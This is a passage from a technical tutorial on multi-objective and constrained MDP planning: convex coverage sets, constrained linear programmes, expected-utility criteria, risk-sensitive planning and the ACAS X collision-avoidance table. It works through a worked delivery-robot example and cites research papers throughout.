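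Stopping there is safe because each policy's total is a straight line when plotted against the weight. If a new policy were best at some weight between two ties, its line would also have to be below the others at one of the ties. The same geometry limits how much can be lost by stopping early. After three runs, an undiscovered policy could improve the total by at most 0.37 minutes at a weight of 13.3 and 0.45 at a weight of 20, so an owner who doesn't mind losing half a minute could skip the last two runs. In general, the program keeps a queue of untested ties, tests the one with the largest possible improvement first, and stops when that improvement is small enough.

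Whiteson and Roijers favour this approach for small and medium numbers of objectives, where it is faster. It also works with any single-objective planner and keeps that planner's guarantees. With many objectives, the number of ties grows quickly and handling all the weights at once becomes faster. Neighbouring weights usually have similar best policies, so a program can save time by starting each run from the previous results.

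### How large the sets become

Convex coverage sets are often small, but Pareto fronts can be very large. Suppose the robot passes ten junctions in a row and can go fast or slow at each. There are 1,024 combinations, and it may be that none dominates another. The convex coverage set never needs more than 11 of them, because as the weight on collisions rises, the junctions switch from fast to slow one at a time, starting with the one where slowing down adds the fewest minutes per collision avoided.

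Policies that change over time make the front larger still. Whiteson and Roijers use a model with one state, two actions whose rewards are (2, 0) and (0, 2), and a discount factor of 0.5. Convex hull value iteration never keeps more than two vectors. A program that keeps every undominated vector has two after the first round, four after the second and eight after the third, so it would have more than a million after 20. The extra vectors come from policies that switch between the actions. These policies can't be ignored, because switching can give more on both objectives than repeating one action. White showed this in 1982 with three actions that yield (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). With a discount factor of 0.9, always choosing (1, 1) gives a total of 10 on each objective, while alternating between the other two gives 15.8 and 14.2.

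The delivery robot's Pareto front becomes infinite if its policy may count failed tries. Suppose the robot always goes slow at the Junction. Trying the direct route once before taking the detour gives 6 minutes and 0.15 collisions, two tries give 5.6 and 0.17, three give 5.52 and 0.174, and no policy dominates any of these. Most of the policies on this front are the same for practical purposes, so an *approximate* Pareto front keeps only enough policies that every other policy has a substitute within a chosen margin. With margins of 0.1 minutes and 0.01 collisions, direct-slow can replace all policies that allow two or more tries.

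Programs that learn by trial have the same problem. Teoh, Varakantham and Vamplew (2025) note in *On Generalization Across Environments in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that the Pareto set can become too large to learn or to retrieve policies from. A set organised by weights is easier to use. For example, a passenger in a self-driving car can enter their weights and get the matching policy. But this works only if the form of the utility function is known.

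### Searching with vectors

Chen, Trevizan and Thiébaux (2023), in *Heuristic Search for Multi-Objective Probabilistic Planning*, extended two heuristic search algorithms, LAO\* and labelled RTDP, to several objectives. Their versions, MOLAO\* and MOLRTDP, store a set of vectors for each state and return a set of undominated policies. (Bryce and others had already used the name MOLAO\* for an algorithm of 2007, as Hayes and colleagues mention.)

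Ruling out parts of the state space is harder with several objectives. Ordinary LAO\* never explores the Yard and the campus behind the robot's service door, because that route takes at least 11 minutes. If the search also counts collisions, and its best estimate for them is zero, the estimate for the service door becomes (11, 0). None of the known policies dominates this, because even detour-slow has 0.05 collisions, so the program has to explore the campus in case a collision-free route exists. If it could establish that every route from the Yard involves at least 0.05 collisions, it could skip the campus, since detour-slow would be quicker and at least as safe.

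The quality of the estimates therefore matters a great deal. In *Admissible Heuristics for Multi-Objective Planning*, Geißer, Haslum and colleagues describe the standard practice of estimating each objective separately and combining the results in one vector, the *ideal point*. At Start, even perfect estimates would give (3.5, 0.05), the time of direct-fast with the collisions of detour-slow, and no policy achieves both. The ideal point is always safe to use, but it is often far too optimistic. Chen and colleagues tested estimates that account to different degrees for chance and for the trade-offs between objectives.

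The search may also have to track more objectives than the user sees. *Multi-Objective Search* (2025), a survey of the field, gives the example of a robot that inspects a structure. The user has two objectives: a short path and many points viewed. But two unfinished paths that have each viewed five points are not interchangeable if the points differ, so the program needs a separate objective for every point until the path is complete. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) adapts vector-valued search for its planner.

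### Choosing from the set

Someone then has to choose a policy. A table is enough for comparing three options, but not dozens of options with three or more objectives. *Design and Evaluation of Adverb Palette* (Shaikh and Goodrich, 2017) presents an interface modelled on an artist's palette. A robot has to cross a town, and red, green and blue stand for going quickly, stealthily and safely. The user mixes colours by dragging them together, and the map highlights the matching path. For example, two drags of red and two of blue mean 50 percent quickly and 50 percent safely.

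To match a mix with a path, the program normalises each objective to a scale from 0 to 1. It then picks the path whose scores p point most nearly in the same direction as the mix h, meaning the one with the highest cosine similarity:

h · p / (‖h‖ ‖p‖)

On this scale, the delivery robot's direct-fast scores (1, 0) for speed and safety, direct-slow scores (0.56, 0.55), and detour-slow scores (0, 1). The program selects direct-slow for an even mix and direct-fast for any mix above about 71 percent speed. It looks for a path whose results have the same proportions as the mix, so the percentages are not weights, and it can select undominated options that no weighted sum would choose. With medium speed available, it would select direct-medium for a mix of 78 percent speed and 22 percent safety.

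Twenty-four people, nearly all of them students, tried the palette and three alternatives: a set of sliders, a colour triangle called the prism, and a map on which they drew their own route. They received written orders, such as to take a path that stays hidden from the enemy and away from buildings, however long it is. People were at least 90 percent accurate with the palette, sliders and prism, but less accurate and much slower when they drew a route. The palette and sliders took about the same time and were equally demanding, while the prism took longer and felt like more work. People rated the palette easiest to use, followed by the sliders.

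The accuracy figure is less impressive than it sounds. Shaikh and Goodrich measured it as the cosine similarity between the mix the order called for and the mix the person chose. If the order is to be quick and safe, an equal mix of all three colours, which the palette shows before the user does anything, already scores 82 percent. The participants were also following someone else's preferences, so the study shows that people could operate the interface. It did not test whether the interface helps people who are unsure what they want, and they are the ones who need a set of policies.

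### Limits in place of weights

A *constrained MDP* has one primary cost to minimise and an upper limit on the expected total of each other cost:

minimise C₀(π) subject to Cᵢ(π) ≤ uᵢ for every limited cost i.

The linear programme over occupation measures, where x(s, a) is the expected number of times the robot takes action a in state s, needs only one extra line per limit. To find the quickest policy with at most 0.25 expected collisions, the planner minimises

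2 x(Start, direct) + 5 x(Start, detour) + 1 x(Junction, fast) + 3 x(Junction, slow)

under the same flow constraints as before and the new condition

0.1 x(Start, direct) + 0.2 x(Junction, fast) + 0.05 x(Junction, slow) ≤ 0.25.

The solution is x(Start, direct) = 1.25, x(Junction, fast) = 0.5 and x(Junction, slow) = 0.5. The robot goes direct, then tosses a fair coin at the Junction to choose between fast and slow. This policy takes 4.5 minutes on average, and its expected number of collisions is exactly the limit, since 0.125 + 0.1 + 0.025 = 0.25. Direct-fast would be quicker but averages 0.325 collisions, which is over the limit. Of the four fixed policies, direct-slow is the quickest within the limit, and it takes a minute longer on average than the policy with the coin toss.

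The coin is needed because of the added limit. A corner of a linear programme has at most as many non-zero variables as it has constraints. Without the limit, there is one flow constraint for each of the two states, which allows one action per state and so no randomness. Each limit allows one more non-zero variable, so a problem with a single limit needs a random choice in at most one state, however large the problem is.

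Constrained problems also have an implied weight. Near the limit of 0.25, allowing 0.01 more collisions would save 0.133 minutes, or 13.3 minutes per collision. An owner who finds that rate absurd has chosen the wrong limit. Without this check, a limit can hide a bad trade-off as easily as a badly chosen weight can. Roijers and colleagues point out that a limit takes absolute priority, so a policy that narrowly misses it ranks below every policy that meets it. If the limit were 0.174 collisions, direct-slow would miss it by 0.001, and detour-slow would be the best of the four fixed policies, at 8 minutes instead of 5.5. By choosing at random and very occasionally taking the detour, the robot could meet that limit in an average of 5.52 minutes.

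The limit applies to the average over many deliveries. On the half of deliveries where the coin comes up fast, the robot has 0.325 expected collisions, the same as with no limit.

### Ruling out the coin

Some decisions should not depend on a coin. Roijers and colleagues mention medical treatment, where random choice may be unethical. To exclude it, the planner has to ensure that only one action in each state has a non-zero x. It can do this with a switch d(s, a) for every action, which must be exactly 0 or 1:

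x(s, a) ≤ M · d(s, a), and Σ d(s, a) = 1 over all actions a in s.

M is any number that x can never exceed; 1.25 is enough here. An action is unavailable if its switch is 0, and only one switch per state can be 1. The result is a *mixed-integer programme*, in which some variables must be whole numbers.

This small change makes the problem much harder. In a linear programme, any point halfway between two permitted solutions is also permitted, and solvers depend on this to move steadily towards the best one. Here, the point halfway between direct-fast and direct-slow is a coin toss, which the switches forbid. A solver therefore has to consider cases. For the robot, it would first ignore the whole-number condition and get 4.5 minutes, with the coin at the Junction. It would then split the problem there:

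- If the Junction is slow, the best solution is direct-slow, at 5.5 minutes.
- If the Junction is fast, the best solution takes 5 minutes but uses a coin at Start. Splitting again, direct breaks the limit and the detour takes 6 minutes.

The answer is direct-slow. The solver could not rule out the fast case immediately, because 5 minutes is less than 5.5. In a large problem, the number of cases can double with each state. For example, deciding where to go slow along a row of junctions is a form of the knapsack problem, which no known algorithm solves quickly in every instance.

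A robot with a memory can do better without flipping a coin, by choosing its later speed according to how many tries the direct route took. If it goes slow when the first try succeeds and fast when it took more tries, it averages 5.1 minutes and 0.205 collisions. Direct-slow's 5.5 minutes is the best time only among policies that always take the same action in the same state. Remembering more of the past can improve the result further in larger problems, but it also makes the policy longer and gives the planner more to compute.

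### Solving constrained problems through weighted ones

If random choices are allowed, the planner can find the policy for a given limit by solving a few weighted problems. In August 2025, Schmalz and Trevizan published an algorithm called CARL that does this with heuristic search. For a trial weight λ on collisions, it computes

L(λ) = the smallest value, over all policies, of minutes + λ × (collisions − 0.25).

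For any policy that respects the limit, the bracketed term is zero or less, so L(λ) cannot exceed the time of the best such policy. CARL searches for the λ that maximizes this lower bound.

For the robot, a weight of 0 gives direct-fast, which exceeds the limit, and a very high weight gives detour-slow, which is well within it. Their lines cross at λ = 16.4, where the planner finds direct-slow and a lower bound of 4.27 minutes. Direct-slow is also within the limit, so the weight should be lower. Its line crosses direct-fast's at λ = 13.3, where L is 4.5 and no policy does better. CARL then mixes these two tied policies with a fair coin, so that the average meets the limit exactly. Optimistic linear support uses the same crossing points, but CARL follows only those that lead towards the limit and never evaluates λ = 20.

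CARL solved far more of the test problems than earlier heuristic methods, which solve a series of growing linear programmes over occupation measures. In three of the five test domains (search and rescue with a drone, stacking explosive blocks, and driving with a risk of flat tyres), it was on average 10 times as fast as the strongest earlier method and 42 times as fast as the weakest. These averages cover only the problems that the methods being compared could always solve. CARL needed to solve an average of only 6.7 weighted problems for each constrained one.

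CARL's advantage depends on the limits. When there are several, CARL adjusts one weight at a time, so it can get stuck where no single adjustment helps and must then switch to a much slower method. This happened in problems with one elevator, where every passenger had limits on waiting time and travel time, and an older method did better. An older method also did better on a printer with unreliable parts when the limit on failures was tight, because its estimates take the limits into account and CARL's do not. Most of the test problems suited CARL, since on average fewer than one limit per problem affected the solution.

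CARL cannot rule out policies that flip a coin. The best lower bound for the robot is 4.5 minutes, while the best policy without randomness takes 5.5, and no weight closes this gap. Schmalz and Trevizan note that an earlier algorithm by Hong and Williams, which searches for the weight in a similar way, needs a second stage that goes through policies without randomness until it finds the best one. This stage needs a lot of computation.

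### Strict priorities

A third option is to rank the objectives and use a lower one only to break ties. If avoiding collisions ranks first, the robot must choose detour-slow because it has fewer collisions than any other policy. It would have to do so even if the detour took an hour. Exact ties are rare when the numbers come from averages, so the top objective usually determines the choice by itself.

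Hayes and colleagues describe a method by Wray and others that relaxes the strict ranking of objectives with *slack*, an amount of the top objective that the planner may give up to improve the next one. The ranking can also depend on the state, so a robot could put safety first near people and speed first in an empty corridor.

Another variant, thresholded ordering, treats all values that meet a threshold as equally good. If the threshold is 0.25 collisions, the robot should pick direct-slow, the quickest policy that meets it. But a program that applies the rule separately in each state gets a different answer. At the Junction, fast and slow both lead to fewer than 0.25 further collisions, so it picks fast. At Start, direct followed by fast would have 0.325 collisions, so it picks the detour and ends up with detour-fast, the one policy nobody should want. Roijers and colleagues report that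 Issabekov and Vamplew found this kind of failure in experiments with learning programs, when a thresholded objective received rewards before the end of a run. A program can avoid it by recording in the state how many collisions the robot has already had, but this multiplies the number of states.

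## What changes when utility is not a weighted sum?

Unless utility is a weighted sum, it can matter whether the planner averages the results before or after applying the utility function. Let G be the vector of total results from one run, which varies by chance from run to run, and let u be the utility function. The *utility of the expected outcome* averages first:

u(E[G])

The *expected utility of the outcome* applies u to each possible result and then averages:

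E[u(G)]

Researchers call the first criterion scalarised expected returns (SER) and the second expected scalarised returns (ESR). ESR is decision theory's expected utility, which Haddawy and Hanks used to rank plans.

*Optimising Utility Functions in Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Rodriguez-Soto, 2026) gives an example of each criterion. The first fits a commuter who follows the same route planner every day and cares about the average travel time over months. The second fits a patient who chooses a treatment once and can't average the result over repetitions. But Hayes and colleagues show that a daily commute can call for either criterion. If the employer is flexible, early days make up for late ones. If the employer fines every late arrival, they don't, and the commuter has to judge each journey by itself. The choice of criterion therefore depends on whether a good run can compensate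 for a bad one, not just on whether the decision is repeated.

### A deadline of six minutes

Suppose for now that the delivery robot's owner cares only about whether each parcel arrives within 6 minutes. A delivery has utility 1 if it is on time and 0 if it is late, so its expected utility is the probability that it is on time.

| Policy | Average minutes | Average collisions | Possible times | Probability of being on time |
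| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| detour-fast | 6 | 0.2 | always 6 | 1 |
| direct-fast | 3.5 | 0.325 | 3, 5, 7, … | 0.96 |
| direct-slow | 5.5 | 0.175 | 5, 7, 9, … | 0.8 |
| detour-slow | 8 | 0.05 | always 8 | 0 |

Detour-fast is now the best policy. Direct-slow dominates it on averages but is late one time in five. Under the other criterion, the first three policies all have utility 1 because their average times are within 6 minutes.

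Discarding policies whose averages are dominated is therefore safe only if the owner judges by averages. A planner that discards dominated value vectors, as convex hull value iteration does, loses this owner's best policy. A safer test compares whole distributions. Considering only time, one policy beats another if it is at least as likely to arrive within every possible limit, and more likely for some. On this test, direct-fast beats direct-slow but does not beat detour-fast, which always arrives within 6 minutes, though never within 5.

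### Plans that need a clock

Direct-fast goes fast at the Junction even when the robot has time to spare. If the first try at the direct route works, the robot is at the Junction at minute 2, and it can go slow and still arrive at minute 5. If the second try works, it gets there at minute 4 and has to go fast. After two failures it will be late whatever it does, so it may as well go slow. This plan is on time with probability 0.96, the same as direct-fast, but its expected collisions are

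0.125 + 0.16 × 0.2 + 0.84 × 0.05 = 0.199

instead of 0.325. None of the four fixed policies can do this, because each of them takes the same action at the Junction every time. The robot needs a clock.

Detour-fast has almost the same number of collisions and is never late, so an owner who cares only about collisions and the deadline has little use for the clock. But the plan with the clock takes 5.18 minutes on average, compared with 6. Suppose the owner also cares about speed, counts a collision as 15 minutes, and counts a late delivery as some further number of minutes, L. The best plan then depends on L:

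| A late delivery counts as | Best plan |
| --- | --- |
| less than 0.25 minutes | direct-slow |
| 0.25 to about 21 minutes | direct, then fast only if the robot reaches the Junction at minute 4 |
| more than about 21 minutes | detour-fast |

The first boundary comes from the choice at the Junction at minute 4, where going fast costs 4 and going slow costs 3.75 + L. The second comes from comparing two whole plans, the plan with the clock, which totals 8.165 + 0.04L, and detour-fast, which totals 9.

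### Why the Bellman equation fails

With a deadline, the best way to continue from the Junction depends on the time already spent, which the Bellman equation ignores. Hayes and colleagues express the problem as an inequality. If R is the total so far and F is the total still to come, then in general

max E[u(R + F)] ≠ u(R) + max E[u(F)],

where each maximum is over the ways to continue.

A planner that considers only the remaining time, and ignores the time already spent, can choose a bad plan. At the Junction, fast and slow both take less than 6 minutes, so the planner picks slow, which has fewer collisions. At Start, it then compares direct followed by slow, which is on time with probability 0.8, with the detour followed by slow, which is always late. It returns direct-slow, although detour-fast would never have been late.

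*Non-Traditional Objective Functions for MDPs* (Koenig, Muise and Sanner) points out that replacing each action's reward with its utility and adding up the results does not work either. Each of the robot's actions takes less than 6 minutes, so each would count as on time, however late the parcel was.

Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, worked out which criteria a planner can optimise exactly with Bellman updates on the ordinary states. They studied problems with a fixed number of steps and no discounting, and found two necessary conditions:

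- *Independence.* If the owner prefers gamble A to gamble B, mixing both with the same third gamble in the same proportion must not reverse the preference. The planner needs this because an action can lead to several states by chance, and it picks the best continuation for each state separately.
- *Translation.* Adding the same amount to every result must not reverse the preference. The planner needs this because whatever the robot has already spent adds to everything that follows.

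Every expected utility meets the first condition, but the median and other quantiles do not. The deadline objective does not meet the second. If the robot sets off one minute late, detour-fast always arrives at minute 7, which is too late. Direct-fast arrives at minute 4 or minute 6 in 96 percent of runs, so it is still on time as often as before and now ranks above detour-fast instead of below it.

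Marthe and colleagues prove that the only continuous criteria that meet both conditions are the average, the exponential utilities, and criteria that rank everything the same way as one of these. Under other criteria, the planner needs the amount the robot has spent so far, so the obvious remedy is to include that amount in its input.

### Adding the totals so far to the state

For the robot, this means recording the time. It may be at Start at minute 0, at minute 2, or too late to meet the deadline. At the Junction, it may have time to go slow, time only to go fast, or no chance of arriving on time, so the two decision points become six. The planner can now treat lateness as an ordinary penalty that it adds on arrival, and value iteration works as before.

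In larger problems, the totals can take a great many values. Koenig and colleagues describe a more compact method, which stores one function for each original state instead of a separate number for every combination of state and total. If L is more than 0.25, the lowest remaining cost at the Junction, as a function of the minutes already spent, is

- 3.75 up to minute 3,
- 4 after that and up to minute 5,
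- 3.75 + L later than that.

These three pieces are enough no matter how finely the clock measures time. The functions are often more complicated, and the number of pieces typically grows as planning proceeds. The planner can then approximate each function with straight segments from above and below, which also bounds the error.

In *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025) call the running total the *stock*. They prove that a planner with the stock in its state can maximise any expected utility if the number of steps is limited and there is no discounting. Their planner also stores the whole distribution of future totals for each state, instead of only an average.

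Marthe and colleagues show that storing distributions does not by itself increase the range of criteria a planner can optimise exactly, because the planner still chooses an action at the Junction without knowing when the robot got there. Combined with the stock, however, distributions let the planner optimise some criteria that are not expected utilities, at least when the number of steps is limited.

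Exact distributions can become too large to store, because the number of possible totals can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Programs therefore keep an approximation, such as N equally likely values. For a fixed policy, Marthe and colleagues bound the error in the distribution by H²Δ/2N, where H is the number of steps and Δ is the range of the reward in one step. With 70 steps, rewards between 0 and 1, and 1,000 values, the bound is 2.45 on a total between 0 and 70. When they tested this case, the actual error was about half the bound.

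A user can also specify a goal through the starting value of the stock. Ávila Pires and colleagues trained a program to play the video game Pong and could then ask for different final scores by changing that value, without retraining it.

Discounting adds a further condition. The planner has to divide the stock by γ after every step to keep past and future rewards on the same scale, so the owner's preferences must not change under this rescaling. Utility functions with jumps can also make the planner fail. Ávila Pires and colleagues give an example with two actions. One yields no reward and leaves the situation unchanged, and the other yields a reward of 1 and ends the run. The owner only wants a discounted total above zero. A reward delayed by one step is slightly smaller but still above zero, so the planner can rate waiting as highly as acting at every step, and wait forever. To rule this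 out, their guarantee for endless discounted problems requires that a small change in the result never has a disproportionate effect on utility. They leave open whether this requirement is necessary.

### Attitudes to risk

Contestants on the quiz show "Who Wants to Be a Millionaire" often take the money they have instead of risking it on a question with a higher average pay-off. Koenig and colleagues use this example to argue that the average is the wrong criterion when a decision is important and made only once. They note that such decisions are typical of several uses of planning, including planning for oil spills and spacecraft.

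Exponential utility can express caution without adding anything to the state. For a total cost C, a cautious planner minimises

(1/λ) ln E[e^(λC)],

where a larger λ means more caution. As λ approaches zero, the result approaches the ordinary average. The method works because e^(λ(a + b)) = e^(λa) × e^(λb). The cost so far multiplies every option by the same factor, so it cannot change their order.

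Take the time the robot needs to get from Start to the Junction. If m is the expected value of e^(λ × time) on the direct route, then

m = e^(2λ) (0.8 + 0.2m), so m = 0.8e^(2λ) / (1 − 0.2e^(2λ)).

Converting m back into minutes gives the certain delay that the owner would consider just as bad:

| λ | Direct route is as bad as a certain |
| --- | --- |
| close to 0 | 2.5 minutes |
| 0.5 | 3.1 minutes |
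| 0.75 | 4.7 minutes |
| 0.8 | 7.6 minutes |

The detour always takes 5 minutes, so an owner with λ above about 0.76 prefers it even if only time matters. When λ reaches about 0.805, the value for the direct route becomes infinite, although the robot is still certain to arrive. This happens because a trip with one more failure is a fifth as likely but now counts at least five times as much. *Existence and Finiteness Conditions for Risk-Sensitive Planning* (2012) describes a small MDP with positive and negative rewards in which the values under exponential utility do not exist. The conditions that exclude such cases differ for cautious and risk-seeking decision makers.

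Exponential utility has other limits. Koenig and colleagues note that people usually become less cautious as they get richer, but an exponential function keeps the attitude to risk constant. It also cannot represent a deadline.

Another cautious criterion, *conditional value-at-risk*, is the average over a chosen share of the worst runs. The slowest fifth of direct-fast deliveries take 5.5 minutes on average, which is still better than detour-fast's 6. The slowest 4 percent take 7.5 minutes, so an owner who looks only at these would choose detour-fast. For a share τ of the runs, the criterion equals the smallest value, over all thresholds c, of

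c + E[max(C − c, 0)] / τ.

For direct-fast with τ = 0.04, the threshold c = 5 gives 5 + 0.1/0.04 = 7.5. Once c is fixed, the planner only has to minimise the average excess over c. This is an expected utility, so the planner can minimise it by including the elapsed time in its state. It then searches for the best c. Ávila Pires and colleagues credit the approach to a 2011 paper by Bäuerle and Ott.

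### Does a best policy always exist?

With a weighted sum and discounting, a finite MDP always has a fixed, non-random policy that is best from every state. Rodriguez-Soto's article, published in July 2026, examines which other utility functions offer a similar guarantee. The answer depends on whether the policy has to be best only from a given state, such as Start, or from all states at once.

In one of Rodriguez-Soto's examples, the first step always yields (1, 0). The agent then chooses between action A, which yields (2, 20), and action B, which yields (3, 1). The user applies a *Chebyshev function*, which measures how far a result (x, y) is from a target and counts only the objective with the largest weighted gap. Here the target is (3.5, 20), and the distance to be made as small as possible is

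max( |3.5 − x|, |20 − y| / 19 ).

| Action | Total from the first state | Distance | Total from the second state | Distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | (3, 20) | 0.5 | (2, 20) | 1.5 |
| B | (4, 1) | 1 | (3, 1) | 1 |

A is better from the first state and B from the second, so an agent that planned again after the first step would switch from A to B, although nothing unexpected had happened. Choosing between them at random doesn't remove the conflict if the user judges by averages, because the best mixture picks A with probability 3/4 from the first state and 1/4 from the second. Rodriguez-Soto proves that it also occurs with √(x² + 1) + y/20, which is smooth and rises with both objectives, so the conflict doesn't depend on the odd shape of the Chebyshev function.

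Rodriguez-Soto calls such policies contradictory and warns that existing algorithms do not detect them, because these algorithms optimise only for the start state. But the conflict in this example arises because the second calculation leaves out the (1, 0) that the agent already has. If we include it, A is best in both states. When the agent maximises the expected utility of the outcome, remembering its totals so far always removes this kind of conflict.

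When chance is involved, this is not enough for the utility of the expected outcome, because the value of one run's result also depends on what happens in the other runs. The planner has to choose the whole policy at Start and stick to it. The average totals are weighted sums of the numbers in the occupation measure, so the planner can search for the numbers that maximise u. This is usually manageable if u is concave, meaning that the utility of an average of two results is never below the average of their utilities.

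The two criteria also call for different kinds of policy. A fixed policy that may choose actions at random can match the averages of any policy with memory from a given start. Memory can help when policies are judged by expected utility, as the robot's clock does, but choosing at random is never better than taking the best of the options.

Some utility functions have no best policy at all. Suppose a single choice yields either (1, 0) or (0, 1), and the user judges by averages with the utility

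u(x, y) = x/2 + y + (1 if x > 0, otherwise 0).

This user mostly wants the second objective but also wants some of the first. If the agent picks the first option with probability p, the utility is 2 − p/2 as long as p is above zero. A smaller p is always better, but at p = 0 the bonus disappears and the utility drops to 1. The agent can therefore get as close to 2 as it likes but never reach it. This matters little in practice, since p = 0.001 gives 1.9995, but the user has not specified how much of the first objective is enough. If the user asked for an average of at least 0.1 on it, p = 0.1 would be the best choice.

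The expected utility of the outcome can have the same problem. In another of Rodriguez-Soto's examples, the agent chooses between rewards of (1, 0) and (0, 1000) at every step, forever, with a discount factor of 0.1. The utility is the sum of the two discounted totals if both are positive, and negative otherwise. The agent therefore has to choose (1, 0) at some point, but it gains by putting this off. Choosing it once, at the first step, gives a utility of 112.1. Waiting until the second step gives 1,011.2, and until the third, 1,101.1. As the delay grows, the utility approaches 1,111.1, which no policy achieves.

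Two of Rodriguez-Soto's results are positive, and both concern the utility of the expected outcome. If u is continuous, there is a best policy from any given state, though it may have to choose actions at random. This is because the expected outcomes that policies can achieve form a closed and bounded region, and a continuous function always has a maximum on such a region. The example with the bonus has no best policy because u jumps at x = 0.

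The second result requires u to be an increasing function of a weighted sum. One fixed, deterministic policy is then best from every state. An increasing function ranks policies exactly as the weighted sum inside it does, so the planner can leave the function out and solve the ordinary weighted problem. For the same reason, the result extends the guarantee less than it may seem to.

This result fails for the expected utility of the outcome, even with a single objective. Suppose the agent receives 10 in the first state and then chooses, in the second, between a certain 19 and an even chance of 30 or 10. Rodriguez-Soto uses a utility that rises steeply from 10 to 200 as the total reward goes from 10 to 20, and then by 10 per unit. If the agent starts in the second state, the certain 19 is better, with a utility of 181 against 155. If it starts in the first state, the gamble is better, with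 300 against 290, because the 10 already received brings every possible total to at least 20, past the steep part. Applying a nonlinear utility function to each run separately changes the agent's attitude to risk.

Rodriguez-Soto also extends the continuity result to the expected utility of the outcome, on the unproven assumption that if any policy can produce a certain total, some fixed policy can too. Rodriguez-Soto concludes that a fixed policy is best from a given state, but the delivery robot shows that this is not true in general. The robot example satisfies the assumption, because a fixed policy of acting at random can produce every possible total. If the penalty for lateness climbs steadily from 0 at minute 6 to 10 at minute 7, instead of jumping, the utility is also continuous. Every plan still has the same score as with a jump of 10, because the robot always arrives on a whole minute.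 The best plan therefore still needs the clock, and a discount factor close enough to 1 would not change that. Rodriguez-Soto does expect that algorithms for this criterion will have to look for policies that change over time.

### Reaching the goal, and at what cost

The robot is certain to reach its goal eventually. If a plan could fail permanently, the expected cost of reaching the goal would no longer be well defined, and the owner would have to decide how much cost to accept for a higher chance of success.

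*GUBS* (Freire and Delgado, 2017) gives the example of a person who wants to cross a river. The person can walk to a bridge 10,000 metres upstream, or walk part of the way and swim, but the current may carry a swimmer down to a waterfall. The further the person walks, the safer the swim. A common rule for such problems is to maximise the probability of reaching the goal and to consider cost only in a tie. Under this strict priority order, the person always walks to the bridge, even if a much shorter walk would make swimming almost perfectly safe.

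One alternative is to let the planner give up at any time for a fixed penalty. But Freire and Delgado prove that, for any penalty, there are problems in which the planner chooses a policy with a lower chance of success, because reaching the goal has a higher cost than giving up. They prove a similar result for discounting.

Their own proposal, GUBS (Goals with Utility-Based Semantic), gives each run the utility

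U = u(C) + K if the run reaches the goal, and U = u(C) if it does not.

C is the total cost, u falls as the cost rises but stays between two limits, and K is a bonus for success. If K is larger than the distance between the limits, every successful run is better than every failed one, however expensive the success. Policies can still trade a little probability for a large saving. If D is the distance between the limits, a policy that succeeds with probability P′ can beat one with a higher probability P only if

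P′ / P > K / (D + K).

Suppose one policy succeeds with probability 0.90 at a cost of 1,000, and another with probability 0.89 at a cost of 1. The strict rule picks the first. With D = 1, GUBS also picks the first if K is above 89, whatever the costs. If K is smaller, GUBS can pick the second. With u(C) = e^(−0.1C), the function Freire and Delgado use in their experiments, it does so when K is below about 80.

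The best GUBS policy depends on the cost already incurred. Suppose K = 1, the bridge would add a cost of 20, and swimming would add 1 and succeed nine times in ten. At the start, swimming has an expected utility of 1.71 and the bridge 1.14. After a cost of 30, swimming has 0.94 and the bridge 1.01. The bridge becomes the better choice once the cost so far reaches about 19. Freire and Delgado therefore include the cost so far in the state. Their planner penalizes each action by the drop in u that it causes, so the penalties add up to the total drop in u. Value iteration can then work backwards from a cost so high that u is practically flat.

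A utility function that keeps falling but never passes a lower limit has to flatten out. As a result, someone who has already incurred a high cost hardly minds incurring more. The flattening also encourages gambling with costs. With e^(−0.1C), an even chance of a cost of 0 or 20 has an expected utility of 0.57, while a certain cost of 10 has a utility of 0.37.

This may explain a weakness in Freire and Delgado's experiments. They tested the methods on a grid of 5 by 100 squares, where crossing by the bridge always succeeded at a cost of 201. With the strongest current, GUBS had a lower probability of success than the penalty and discount methods at the same average cost. They attributed this to the function being risk-averse, but it is risk-seeking under Koenig and colleagues' classification. The results improved when Freire and Delgado replaced the 0.1 in the exponent with smaller numbers,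 which bring the function closer to a straight line over the costs that occur.

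## How have such planners been used in practice?

The plan that has gone furthest into practical use is a table of advice for airline pilots. It is part of ACAS X, a family of aircraft collision avoidance systems that balance the risk of a collision against needless alerts.

### A table that advises pilots

For about thirty years, large airliners have carried the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, or TCAS. It projects the paths of both aircraft in straight lines, and if the projected paths come too close, it instructs the pilots to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed. Engineers wrote and adjusted its rules by hand over many years. *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (2010) reports that nobody could justify some of them anymore. The rules were also hard to change. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer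 and Olson, 2013) notes that the latest revision took nearly six years although it changed very little.

TCAS also assumes that pilots follow its advice. In 2002, over Überlingen in Germany, it advised one crew to climb, but they followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend. The other crew obeyed TCAS and descended too, and the aircraft collided. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012), in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, argue that TCAS could have prevented this by detecting the first crew's descent and telling the second to climb.

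In 2009 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began formal research on a replacement, and MIT Lincoln Laboratory developed it as a Markov decision process:

- **States.** A state describes the positions and velocities of the two aircraft. The model may need as many as 10 million states.
- **Actions.** The system can issue no alert or one of the advisories that TCAS uses, such as "level off" or "climb at 1,500 feet per minute".
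- **Probabilities.** A statistical model predicts where each aircraft will be next, including how soon the pilots will respond to an advisory.
- **Costs.** A near mid-air collision, meaning that the aircraft pass within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally, has a very large cost. Alerts have small costs, with extra charges for strengthening an advisory or reversing its direction.

The ratio between the penalties for a near-collision and for an alert determines when an alert is worthwhile. If the penalty for a near-collision were 10,000 times the penalty for an alert, the system should alert only when doing so lowers the chance of a near-collision by more than one in 10,000.

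The planner works backwards from the moment of a possible collision and finds, for every state, the action with the lowest expected penalty. In 2012 this took about 10 minutes on a desktop computer and produced a table of about 300 megabytes. All planning happens before the flight. Once a second during the flight, the onboard computer uses its noisy sensors to estimate how probable each nearby state is, then uses these probabilities to look up the best advisory in the table.

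Some of the results surprised people who had worked on TCAS for years. In a simplified version of the model, if two level aircraft are at nearly the same altitude, the best policy is sometimes to delay the alert, which TCAS does not do. After a short wait it is clearer which aircraft will end up higher, so the system is less likely to give an advisory it later has to reverse.

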